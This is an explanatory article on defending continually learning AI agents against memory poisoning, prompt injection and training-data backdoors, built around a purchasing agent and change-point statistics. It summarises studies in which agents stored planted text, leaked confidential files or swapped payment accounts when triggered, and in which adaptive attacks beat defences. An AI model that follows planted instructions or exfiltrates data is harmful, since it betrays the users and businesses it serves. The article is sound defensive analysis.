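# Telling real change from planted evidence in agents that keep learning

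## What the agent has to tell apart

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that reads information, chooses its next step and carries it out with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. An agent that keeps learning also revises what it has stored, so what it reads now affects its later decisions. When the world changes, some of its beliefs (the stored content it acts on) become wrong, and it has to replace them. But anyone who can put text or numbers where the agent will read them can exploit this updating. If the agent accepts a false item as news, it replaces a correct belief with a false one. It therefore has to accept real changes and reject planted ones, even though both arrive through the same channels and can look alike.

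Statisticians have worked on part of this problem for about a century. Change-point detection, the family of methods for deciding whether and when the distribution behind a data stream has changed, began in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026). Researchers considered attackers only later. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) complained that most techniques for changing data still treated every change as benign and fixable by updating the model.

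### Written memory and model weights

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) call an agent "self-evolving" only if it updates its own reusable state while it runs, in ways that change what it does later. An agent that only looks things up in a fixed set of documents does not learn in this sense. The reusable state can include tool definitions and workflows, but the two forms that matter most here are written memory and the model's weights.

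Written memory is records outside the model, such as notes, summaries and tables. The agent searches them and copies the relevant ones into the model's input. The weights are the numbers inside the model, tuned by training, that determine how it responds to any input. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares written memory to a diary, which helps only if its owner opens it to the right page. A change in the weights is more like a lesson that a person has absorbed and carries everywhere. Most deployed agents learn through written memory, and their weights stay as they were at release. Such agents can still improve a lot. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and a memory of past outcomes and corrections reached 2.6 times the single-attempt success rate of a version that could only search a fixed document store, and it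 solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

Information is also easier to remove from a written memory than from a model's weights. A person can open a written record, check its date and source, and correct or delete it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes external memory as more work to consult but open to inspection and "in principle, reversible", and weights as quick to consult but opaque to an audit. Deleting a record may not be enough, though, because its content can survive in summaries that the agent made from it, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out. Once training has spread an experience across the weights, its effects are hard to trace, and repeated updates can erase older knowledge or turn a passing error into a lasting one. The system in *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) uses both, updating its memory quickly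 and its weights less often. That order also makes sense for planted material, which is easiest to remove while it is still a separate record.

A malicious instruction on a web page would ordinarily vanish when the session ends. But if the agent automatically writes what it reads into memory, Xu and colleagues warn, the instruction can come back in later sessions. An injection that enters the agent's lasting memory and affects what it does afterwards is called *memory poisoning*.

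### A purchasing agent with ten price feeds

Restaurant buying is a convenient and realistic example. *How Skyline Chili's purchasing co-op put 20 AI 'direct reports' to work* (Cansler, 2026) describes a co-operative whose AI monitors the business and helps it find margin losses in weeks instead of months. EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* describes an agent that prepares orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft.

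Suppose an agent buys cooking oil for a restaurant chain. Every morning it reads the price of a case from ten feeds. While the market is steady, the quotes have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them lie between 90 and 110, and the feeds vary independently. In this example, a real shift in the market raises the mean to 110. A single quote of 110 is not unusual even in a steady market, where about one quote in six is that high or higher. The average of the ten quotes varies much less, with a standard deviation of 10/√10, or about 3.2. The agent judges offers against its current price estimate. It also records each supplier's bank account in written memory and pays invoices to the recorded account.

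### Regime change, noise and injection

A *regime change* is a lasting change in the process that produces the agent's observations, so that old beliefs become wrong. Machine-learning researchers usually call it concept drift. The change may be sudden, as when an export ban raises the price of oil from 100 to 110 overnight. It may be gradual, with old and new mixed for a time. For example, if suppliers adopt a new price list one after another, quotes around 100 and quotes around 110 arrive side by side for some weeks. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) lists incremental change, which moves slowly through intermediate values, as a separate type. An old regime may also recur, as when oil costs 110 every winter and 100 every summer. Recurrence is a problem for an agent that discounts observations only by age, because such a method treats a returning regime as new,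 as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes.

Bank accounts change too, though seldom and in one step: the supplier moves to another bank and sends a notice.

Noise reflects neither a lasting change nor anyone's intent. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, trace it to random variation, faulty measurement and human error. Such random errors vary in all directions, so averaging reduces them, and they do not form lasting patterns. The standard remedy is to wait, because a new regime must remain stable for some time before a detector can distinguish it from noise (Khan and Sadaoui).

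An *injection* is an observation, document or record that someone places in order to change what the agent believes or does. That person chooses the direction of its errors, so averaging does not cancel them. An *isolated injection* consists of scattered items that look like outliers. If one of ten price feeds shows 200 one morning, that day's average rises from 100 to 110, but anyone who looks at the quotes separately will spot the odd one. A *coherent injection* consists of items that agree with each other and together imitate a regime change. Korycki and Krawczyk also draw this distinction in their taxonomy of attacks on data streams. Suppose an oil seller controls four of the feeds and makes them show prices around 125, with ordinary scatter, day after day. The average of the ten settles at 110 while the market price stays at 100. Waiting does not help, because the seller can keep supplying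 false prices.

For the bank account, the planted change is a letter with the supplier's letterhead and a fraudster's account number. One letter is enough because the fraudster doesn't have to shift an average, and the agent doesn't have many honest observations that would make the letter look unusual.

A change is real if the thing the belief is about has changed, even if someone changed it maliciously. A cartel that drives oil to 110 has caused a regime change, while a seller who only makes the feeds show a higher price has caused an injection. Sethi and Kantardzic use the term "adversarial drift" for a malicious but real change, in which attackers alter their own behaviour to get past a classifier, as fraudsters do when they adopt new tricks. The defender then has to learn the new pattern.

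### Two errors that pull against each other

The agent can make the mistake of following a planted change or of ignoring a real one. With the oil price, following a planted rise means paying 110 for oil that the market sells at 100, and ignoring a real rise means turning down every fair offer until the kitchens run short. With the bank account, the first mistake is worse. An agent that accepts the fraudster's letter sends whole payments to a thief, while one that holds back a genuine notice pays late or has a payment returned from a closed account. The agent should therefore be much slower to change an account number than a price estimate.

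No rule that treats all input alike can both follow real changes and keep out attacks. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of memory, where the agent must store new items that reflect real changes but not those that come from an attack. Most earlier tests covered either updating or poisoning, so a memory that stored everything could do well on the first kind, and one that never altered a stored fact could do well on the second. Zhao and colleagues tested both, and counted an answer only if it was correct and the records behind it included all the evidence it needed, up to date and free of attacks.

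A memory manager is the model that decides what to store and which records to use. An untrained one scored 40.6 percent on ordinary inputs, 9.0 percent when a fact had changed, and 5.0 percent when someone had planted evidence. A-Mem, a memory system that never deletes a note, scored 50.3 percent on ordinary inputs and zero under attack. A-MemGuard, a defence that discards records inconsistent with the others, raised the score under attack to 21.3 percent but lowered the score on ordinary inputs to 33.3 percent, because it also discarded valid records.

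Making the manager more cautious or more trusting tends to swap one error for the other, but making it better at telling changes from attacks can reduce both. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on examples of both changes and attacks, all three scores rose, to 57.3, 28.5 and 34.0. This is encouraging, but the attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the defence. The test also had only 47 attacked items, and the trained manager still passed on a planted record in more than half of them.

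Neural network researchers knew a milder version of this conflict, the stability–plasticity dilemma, long before language-model agents existed. A system that changes easily enough to learn quickly also loses or corrupts what it knew. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same dilemma in agents that rewrite their own memory. An attacker can exploit both sides of it. Korycki and Krawczyk observe that data planted in a quiet period can force a needless adaptation, while data planted during a real change can slow or cancel the adaptation. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, produced both effects at once with daily air-pollution readings from Beijing. An existing robust method found two change points in the original data. After Li and Yu contaminated the readings, it found only the false change point they had planted.

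### False alarms, delay and the attacker's share

Change-point detection has measures for the two errors. A *false alarm* signals a change when none has happened. The *average run length* is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes, so longer is better. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the tradeoff between false alarms and delay with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With the alarm threshold at 2, the detector signals the change after 60 observations. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make it react faster, but it then raises a false alarm at observation 112.

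We can do the same calculation by hand for the oil price, treating each morning's ten quotes as one observation and assuming normally distributed scatter. The agent declares a change whenever the day's average exceeds a set limit. With the limit at 105, it catches a rise to 110 on the first morning 94% of the time, but raises a false alarm about every 18 days when the market is steady. Raising the limit to 110 increases the average run length to nearly 1,300 days, or about three and a half years, but the agent then takes two mornings on average to detect the same rise.

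An agent that never declares a change and merely keeps a running estimate faces the same exchange. Let each morning's estimate be a fraction α of yesterday's estimate plus a fraction 1 − α of the new average. By the formula in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, the expected estimate k mornings into a sudden rise from 100 to 110 is

α^k · 100 + (1 − α^k) · 110.

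With α = 0.9, the estimate takes about a week to get halfway. With α = 0.5, it takes one morning, but its remaining noise is two and a half times as large. The formula doesn't depend on where the numbers came from, so the estimate climbs towards a planted 110 as fast as towards a real one.

A run length of 1,300 days also assumes that nobody is trying to set off the alarm, and the seller with four feeds could set it off this week. Designers therefore need one more quantity, the *contamination share* ε, which is the largest fraction of observations that they assume an attacker controls. In the model that Li and Yu use, each observation comes from the honest process with probability at least 1 − ε and otherwise from any distribution the attacker chooses, which may change from one moment to the next. One captured feed out of ten corresponds to ε = 0.1, and four to 0.4. Li and Yu require ε to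 stay below one half, because at or above that point finding the real changes may be impossible whatever the other conditions. Designers have to set ε from what they know about who can reach the feeds, because they can't work it out from the prices.

### The order of the work

The designer of the purchasing agent does best to start by listing everyone who can write to it. The list shows which channels an attacker could control, and therefore what the agent could determine from the data however long it waited. Where the data are not enough, the designer also needs prior probabilities for how often attacks and real shifts occur (the prior chance of a shift at the next step is the *hazard rate*). These priors, together with the harm each of the two errors would do, guide the choice of alarm threshold. The designer then needs price estimates that a few planted quotes cannot distort, and a way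 to weigh sources by *provenance*, the recorded origin of each item, including everything it derives from. Ten feeds that copy one website count as one source. Manipulation in small steps needs separate monitoring. A proposed change that passes all this still waits in *quarantine*, apart from the beliefs the agent acts on, until a check confirms it. The agent then adopts it in stages. Testing comes last, with real and planted changes in the same test, because an agent that never learned anything would pass a test made only of attacks.

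## Listing who can change what the agent believes

The list starts from the agent's beliefs, because the same channel can be harmless to one belief and dangerous to another. A stranger's email can hardly change what the agent believes about the oil price, but it may be enough to replace the bank account details the agent has for a supplier. For each belief the agent acts on, or each group of similar ones, the designer writes down every channel that can change it, everyone who can write to that channel, and the harm a wrong change would do. If the model's weights also change after release, each kind of weight update needs an entry too.

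### Channels and the people behind them

The channels to look for are users' messages, web pages and other documents, the output of tools such as the price feeds, messages from other agents, the agent's own summaries, and training data. The summaries are easy to forget because no outsider writes them directly. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways agents come to store lasting memories. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing instruction from its developer to save whatever seems useful. It may compress a long conversation into a summary when the model's input is nearly full or the session ends. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, which developers call a skill.

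An outsider can get a false statement stored without instructing the agent to store it. When there is no explicit instruction, the model judges what is worth keeping, and the outsider can sway that judgement by making the statement look useful or repeating it in several places. Most systems then store the result without checking it. Everyone whose text was in the model's input when the agent wrote a summary can therefore change what the summary says. Tracing a summary back to them is much easier if the agent has recorded where its content came from.

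For the purchasing agent, the list might look like this:

| What the agent holds | Channels that can alter it | Who can write to them | Cost of a wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price estimate | Ten price feeds | Feed operators, and any seller who controls a feed | About 10 too much per case, or missed offers, until the estimate recovers |
| Supplier's bank account | Emails, letters, staff messages | Anyone who can send the agent a message | Every payment until someone notices, often beyond recovery |
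| Notes on suppliers, such as "delivers on time" | Web pages, emails, the agent's own summaries | Suppliers, their competitors, anyone who can post a review | Months of orders from a worse supplier |
| Buying procedures | Records of finished tasks, messages from other agents | Anyone, human or agent, who can give the agent a task | The same mistake in every later order of that type |
| Model weights, if they change | Public web text, the company's own task records | Anyone who can publish a page or get text into the records | A fault that is hard to find and may require retraining |

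Staff never edit the agent's buying procedures, but they may be able to change them through the tasks they give it, so the entry for those procedures is cautious. Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, tested an attacker with the same access, who could submit tasks and read the replies but could not touch the skills or the program that writes them. A hidden rule still got into the skills through the records of the attacker's tasks. The agents then carried out the attacker's chosen action on 46 to 71 percent of the tasks that contained a trigger phrase, depending on the model and the skill system. In one scenario the paper describes, an agent that edits invoices silently swaps the payment account. Checking the purchasing agent's stored account numbers would not catch a rule like that, because the stored numbers would still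 be correct.

### From a planted sentence to a wrong action

A planted record does harm only if the agent stores it, retrieves it later and acts on it. An agent can resist the attack at one of these steps but not at another, so a single success rate means little unless we know which steps it covers.

Dash and colleagues measured the storage of planted text separately from its later use. Their benchmark has 3,240 cases in which an agent comes across planted text during an ordinary task, such as working with files, email or web pages. They ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the language model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34 percent of cases and HERMES in 67 percent. When a user later asked about a related matter, the stored record influenced OpenClaw in 17 percent of cases and HERMES in 65 percent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of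 attack and averaging the results gives a combined rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for HERMES.

Since both systems used the same model, the difference must come from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more readily, summarises sooner and loads its memory into the model's input at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The gap in storage was widest for false statements that sounded like useful background and contained no instruction. OpenClaw stored 8 percent of these and HERMES stored 65 percent.

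Such statements are also the hardest for a filter to catch. Dash and colleagues tested four filters built to detect planted instructions. The best one flagged 84 percent of the attacks that had visible signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43 percent of those that read like ordinary content, as a letter announcing a new account number would. The results are limited because the researchers used one model and, in several task types, gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block instead of letting the agent fetch it.

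In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) compared six models by hiding false statements about the user in 700 test documents, including news articles, legal filings and code. In one memory design, the model decided what to save. In the other, a separate program watched the conversation and saved for it. When the model decided, it stored false preferences and beliefs at rates from 64 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For statements meant to change the agent's later actions, the rates ranged from 6.5 percent, again for Claude, to 97 percent. The separate program stored less for every model. The models' training doesn't explain all of these differences, because GPT-5.5's rate dropped when the researchers presented the documents and the memory tool in the style used for Claude or Gemini.

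After a statement was planted, the attack's success depended mostly on whether the later request was related to it. The memory system retrieved the statement for 90 to 98 percent of related requests and 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. When it was retrieved in a related agent task, the model took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of cases. Over all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations and 3 to 66 percent of related agent tasks, but in at most 5 percent of unrelated ones. This does little to limit an attacker, since a fraudster needs the false account number to come up only when the agent pays that supplier.

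An agent that has stored a planted instruction without acting on it may not yet have had a task that gave it the chance. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) placed a document among an agent's company files containing an instruction to copy outgoing email to an outside address. Of 29 hosted models tested in October 2026, 18 sent the attacker a confidential document in at least one run. Three others that Leong tested more heavily never did so in 40 runs each, but in those runs the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the text and asked the same three models to send it, they leaked the document in 20, 5 and 6 runs out of 20. Similarly, a purchasing agent that nobody has yet asked to pay an invoice will look safe whatever its memory contains. Leong's document collection was so small that the agent nearly always found the planted file, so the figures don't measure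 how often an agent would come across one.

How long the effect lasts depends on the memory system. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 long series of tasks, planting a single observation early in each series and then letting the agent keep working and updating its memory. In series with only one kind of task, the planted text produced the attacker's behaviour in 8 to 21 percent of later tasks. Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time, so most of the variation arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, stores the full text of a session but retrieves short facts about how people and things are related, which often leave out the planted instruction. It returned planted material in a third of later tasks, compared with 90 percent for A-MEM, which searches whole session notes.

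A fuller memory gave some protection. Yang and colleagues also ran series that mixed four kinds of task, with and without about 50 harmless conversations already in memory. With those conversations, 0 to 5 percent of tasks were affected, a lower share for every system than without them, because the planted text competed with more entries at retrieval. A newly deployed agent with little in its memory is therefore probably the easiest to steer. A low share can still be a serious risk, because one affected task is enough to do harm when an agent has access to a bank account. For one system, Memora, only 5 percent of later tasks were affected, but 45 percent of the series contained at least one of them.

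### True records that mislead

Checking whether each item is true would not stop every attack. Suppose a supplier has delivered late eight times out of ten, and the agent's memory keeps only the two punctual deliveries. Both records are true, yet the agent will conclude that the supplier is reliable. Or suppose the agent has paid small invoices without a second approval and nothing went wrong. If it stores that experience as "no second approval needed", the lesson is right for small invoices but wrong for large ones.

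*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects and three others: writing a false memory directly, adding fabricated evidence, and changing the order in which the agent processes its experiences. Each of six models answered the same question with no memory, with a properly formed memory and with a manipulated one. A question counted only if the model behaved properly in the first two conditions, so the results cover only questions the model could handle without manipulation. Averaged over the five manipulations, the manipulated memory produced the bad behaviour in 35 to 84 percent of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and in 49 to 87 percent when the model answered in its own words.

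Selection alone did a lot of harm. The good and bad memories held the same number of experiences from the same pool and differed only in which ones were chosen. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly on 29 percent of the questions with the bad selection and on 96 percent with the whole pool. When Pan and colleagues applied valid experiences too broadly, the same model was right 99 percent of the time in the circumstances the experiences fit and 27 percent of the time outside them. Order also mattered, as the model behaved properly on 78 percent of questions after processing the experiences in random order, but on 42 percent when the researchers had chosen the order to mislead it.

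Pan and colleagues arranged these conditions themselves, so they showed that the models are susceptible, not that an outsider could create the conditions. An outsider could often control at least the selection. A supplier chooses which references to send, and an oil seller could fill a feed with genuine quotes from the most expensive region in the country. The third column of the table should therefore include people who choose what the agent sees, even if they write none of it. Memory defences helped little. The best of five reduced the average success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 8.2 percentage points, mostly by undoing the effect of order, and selection worked slightly better with that defence than without it.

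### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies already try to plant memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The prompts were usually in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and free software for making such buttons is easy to find.

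These were attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many succeeded. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a manipulated recommendation is hypothetical. All the cases were advertising, not theft, but an attacker could plant a false account number the same way.

A link can carry a pre-filled request, which reaches the agent as if the user had typed it. On the purchasing agent's list, "staff messages" therefore has to include anyone whose link a member of staff might click. Dash and colleagues assumed that an attacker cannot speak through the user's own messages, which seems reasonable because staff have to log in, but pre-filled requests are an exception. Microsoft also notes that trust in a website can spread to the comments strangers leave on it, so people other than the owner may be writing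 on a "trusted" page.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, Claude in 24 and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in their experiments, so the results show that the laboratory findings carry over to real products, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Dash and colleagues list cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock among real-world incidents, but these were also demonstrations of a weakness by security researchers.

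### The attacker's share and the attacker's number

To use a list of possible attackers in calculations, a designer has to estimate five quantities for each attacker: the share of the data they control, the number of items they can plant, the number of independent sources they can capture, how long their material stays active, and how much they know about the detector.

Share and number are easy to confuse because, with a fixed amount of data, one determines the other. Adding honest data lowers the share of false data but not the number of false items. The oil seller's four false feeds out of ten raise the average by 10. If the agent added 90 honest feeds, the same four would make up 4 percent of the data and raise the average by only 1. The share matters here, so adding honest data is a defence. It would not help against the fraudster's one letter, whose effect would be the same however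 many honest price quotes the agent added.

Someone who can add a few hundred documents to a model's training data may be able to change how the model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, as is usual, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They then mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough, and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed that an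 attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

The same held when Souly and colleagues further trained a finished model on a smaller set of examples. With the number of planted examples fixed, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well the planted ones worked. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the planted rule. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which offsets any dilution.

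How widely this finding applies is less certain. In its summary, Anthropic limits it to simple, low-stakes backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test that, with a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text, then trained the models further on clean data as agents that run commands on a computer. Given 32 tries at each request containing the trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once on 93 percent of the requests, compared with 13 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The largest model still ran the command on some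 requests when only 0.0005 percent of the text was poisoned. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so the share and the total amount of poisoned text rose and fell together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. However, 0.0005 percent of their text is about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents of the earlier study, which may not be a coincidence.

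Where planted text competes with ordinary text on the same matter, dilution works again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at the general quality of a model and not at a hidden trigger. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. It followed approximately

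Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the size of the model and how far its training has gone. A smaller share therefore does less damage.

Planted opinions seem to lie in between. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested the effect of planting text that favoured one name over another in public discussions, at 0.001 to 0.1 percent of the training tokens. The smallest model's preference shifted by 3 percentage points at the lowest dose and by 19 at the highest. After further training on instructions, that model kept about 40 percent of the shift, while the largest models kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more affected after further training. One possible explanation is that ordinary training covers the subject of a planted preference but seldom includes a trigger.

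To apply this to each line of the table, the designer can ask whether honest data about the same belief would dilute a planted item. For the price estimate it would, so the designer needs ε. For account numbers, procedures and hidden triggers it mostly would not, so the number of items an attacker can plant matters instead, even if it is only one.

### Sources, persistence and knowledge of the detector

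The number of independent sources is the number of separate parties an attacker would have to control or deceive. The seller's four feeds count as one source because the seller controls them all, and it could meet a requirement that four feeds agree without anyone else's help. If the feeds belonged to four unconnected firms, the seller would have to corrupt all four.

Persistence is how long an injection keeps working after the attacker stops. For the oil price it is short, because the running estimate falls back as quickly as it rose once the false quotes end. A false account number stays until someone corrects it, and by then it may have spread. Yang and colleagues distinguish between the original record surviving and the agent writing new records that carry the planted content, which they call propagation. In 18 to 40 percent of the sessions where planted material came back, depending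 on the memory system, at least part of it came from these later records. For example, after paying the fraudster once, the purchasing agent might note that it had paid the supplier at the new account without problems, and the note would look like independent support for the letter.

A defence that tests well can fail once the attacker knows how it works. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the models a warning against saving memories from outside documents, and used an automatic procedure to improve its wording. The warning cut the storage rate for false preferences and beliefs from 99 percent to zero on GPT-5.4, and from 95 to 6 percent on Kimi-K2.6. When they let the attack adapt to the defended prompt, the rate rose to 65 percent on Kimi but only to 3 percent on GPT-5.4. Marking outside text as untrusted kept Kimi below 5 percent even against the adapted attack, but left GPT-5.4 at 84 percent.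 Claude and Gemini stayed at or near zero with either defence. Designers therefore cannot assume that a defence tested on one model will work on another.

Inside knowledge of a memory system can help an attacker even if they don't know about any defence. Yang and colleagues had a second model refine the planted text using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. The share of affected tasks rose from 15 to 46 percent for one system, Letta, but only from 8 to 9 percent for another, Graphiti.

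The oil seller can do the same. Suppose the seller knows that the agent raises an alarm when the day's average exceeds 110. Four feeds showing around 110, with ordinary scatter, put the average at 104. The alarm would then go off about once in 35 mornings, and until it did, the agent's price estimate would be 4 too high.

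## When the data alone cannot decide

A seller that keeps its false quotes just under the alarm limit exploits one detector, and a better detector might still catch it. If the seller controls a large enough share of the quotes, about 28 percent for the oil price, no detector can catch it, because a false rise and a real one can produce identical streams of prices.

### Huber's contamination model

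The calculation rests on the model behind the contamination share, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s. Each observation comes from the distribution

(1 − ε)F + εH,

where F is the distribution of honest observations, H is any distribution at all, and ε is the contamination share. The agent sees each quote but not which of the two distributions produced it. H usually stands for an attacker, but it also covers stale or faulty data that nobody planted.

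Li and Yu count only a change in F as a change point, so when a seller starts planting high quotes, the correct verdict is still "no change".

The share ε also limits how far an attacker can distort the stream. Statisticians often measure the distance between two distributions by their *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Contamination moves a distribution by at most ε on this measure, a fact that *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) uses in its proofs. For instance, if 16 percent of quotes in a steady market are above 110, an attacker with a share of 10 percent can raise that figure to at most about 24 percent, by planting only quotes above 110.

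### Two explanations for the same prices

Suppose for now that the agent pools all its quotes without recording which feed each came from. It has to choose between two explanations. Either the market mean is still 100 and someone is planting high quotes, or the mean has risen to 110 and some quotes are misleadingly low, perhaps because several feeds haven't caught up. Let F₀ and F₁ be the honest distributions before and after the rise, and H₀ and H₁ the contamination that goes with each. The agent sees the same stream either way if

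(1 − ε)F₀ + εH₀ = (1 − ε)F₁ + εH₁.

Rearranging gives (1 − ε)(F₀ − F₁) = ε(H₁ − H₀). The probabilities that H₀ and H₁ give to an event differ by at most 1, so the right-hand side is never more than ε. The total variation distance between F₀ and F₁ can therefore be at most

ε / (1 − ε).

Conversely, whenever the distance is within this limit, some contamination makes the two streams identical. If the market is steady, the attacker plants quotes at the prices that a real rise would make more common, and if it has risen, at the prices that were more common before. The number of quotes at each price is then the same in both streams. Li and Yu use this construction in one of their proofs.

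For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the distance is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where d is the shift in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. The oil price shifts by one standard deviation, from 100 to 110. The event that separates the two markets best is a quote above 105, which has a probability of 31 percent before the rise and 69 percent after it, so the distance is 0.38. Setting ε/(1 − ε) equal to 0.38 gives ε ≈ 0.28. The same formula gives the largest shift that is undecidable at other shares:

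| Contamination share ε | ε/(1 − ε) | Largest undecidable shift, in standard deviations | The same shift in the oil price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 28% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.13 | 11.3 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.93 | 19.3 |
| 50% | 1 | no limit | no limit |

The agent can still recognise a rise of 10 in the long run if two of its ten feeds are captured, but not if three are. When 28 percent of the quotes are planted, those in the steady market all lie above 105 and those in the risen market all lie below it. The stream averages 105 in both cases, and the agent can't tell from it whether the honest mean is 100 or 110.

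The argument requires some quotes to be misleading under both explanations. If the agent could be sure that a real rise would come with no misleading quotes, the seller could not imitate it perfectly. During a fake rise, the honest feeds would keep producing low prices, so at least 11 percent of all quotes would be below 90, compared with 2 percent after a real rise with no misleading quotes. But the agent can seldom be sure of that, because a gradual rise also leaves some low quotes for a time.

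### Why more data does not help

If the quotes are independent and each has the same distribution under both explanations, then a year of quotes does too. A detector's alarm depends only on the quotes, so it goes off equally often whether the rise is real or false. Limiting false alarms to 5 percent therefore also limits detections to 5 percent. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for monitoring that never ends. If a change is small enough for contamination to hide, any detector with at most an α chance of ever raising a false alarm will, for some stream with a real change, have at least a 1 − α chance of never raising the alarm.

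More data reduces random error. After a year the agent would know very precisely that its quotes average 105, but it still wouldn't know whether that average reflected a real change or planted quotes. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows more generally that the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve is of the order of the larger of two quantities, one that shrinks as the sample grows and one that depends on ε and stays the same.

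An agent in this position can still narrow down the answer. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, pointed out that the usual assumptions of robust statistics don't determine the honest mean, but often let us bound it. Suppose the pooled quotes look like the steady market, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the attacker's share is at most 10 percent. The honest mean is lowest if the planted quotes are the highest tenth, and highest if they are the lowest tenth, so it lies between about 98 and 102. With a share of 30 percent, the range is 95 to 105. The range doesn't shrink with time, but a buyer can still use it to tell that an offer of 94 is below the market mean whichever explanation is right.

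Only a careful attacker can plant evidence that can't be told from real change using the data alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why. Planted data that resembles the real data can bias the result only a little, and planted data that pushes harder starts to look different, so an algorithm can separate it out. *USAD* (2026) gives an example with an image classifier. The harmless change was a different set of ordinary photographs, and the attack was a standard one that alters pixels slightly to make the classifier err. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless batches, each of two statistics flagged more than 99.5 percent of the attacked ones. That attack makes no attempt to resemble new photographs, so the result doesn't show how well the statistics would detect one that did.

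### How large a change has to be

The table above assumes that the agent knows the shape of the honest distribution. Li and Yu assume only that honest observations have a standard deviation of at most σ. They proved that no method is guaranteed to find the changes in a record when

κ/σ ≲ √max(ε, log(n)/L).

Here κ is the size of the smallest jump in the honest mean, n is the number of observations in the record, and L is the length of the shortest stable stretch. The sign ≲ means "at most a constant times". Finding the changes means counting them correctly and locating them with an error that becomes negligible compared with the length of the record. Below the boundary, the expected error in the worst case is at least an eighth of the record, which is about six weeks if the record covers a year.

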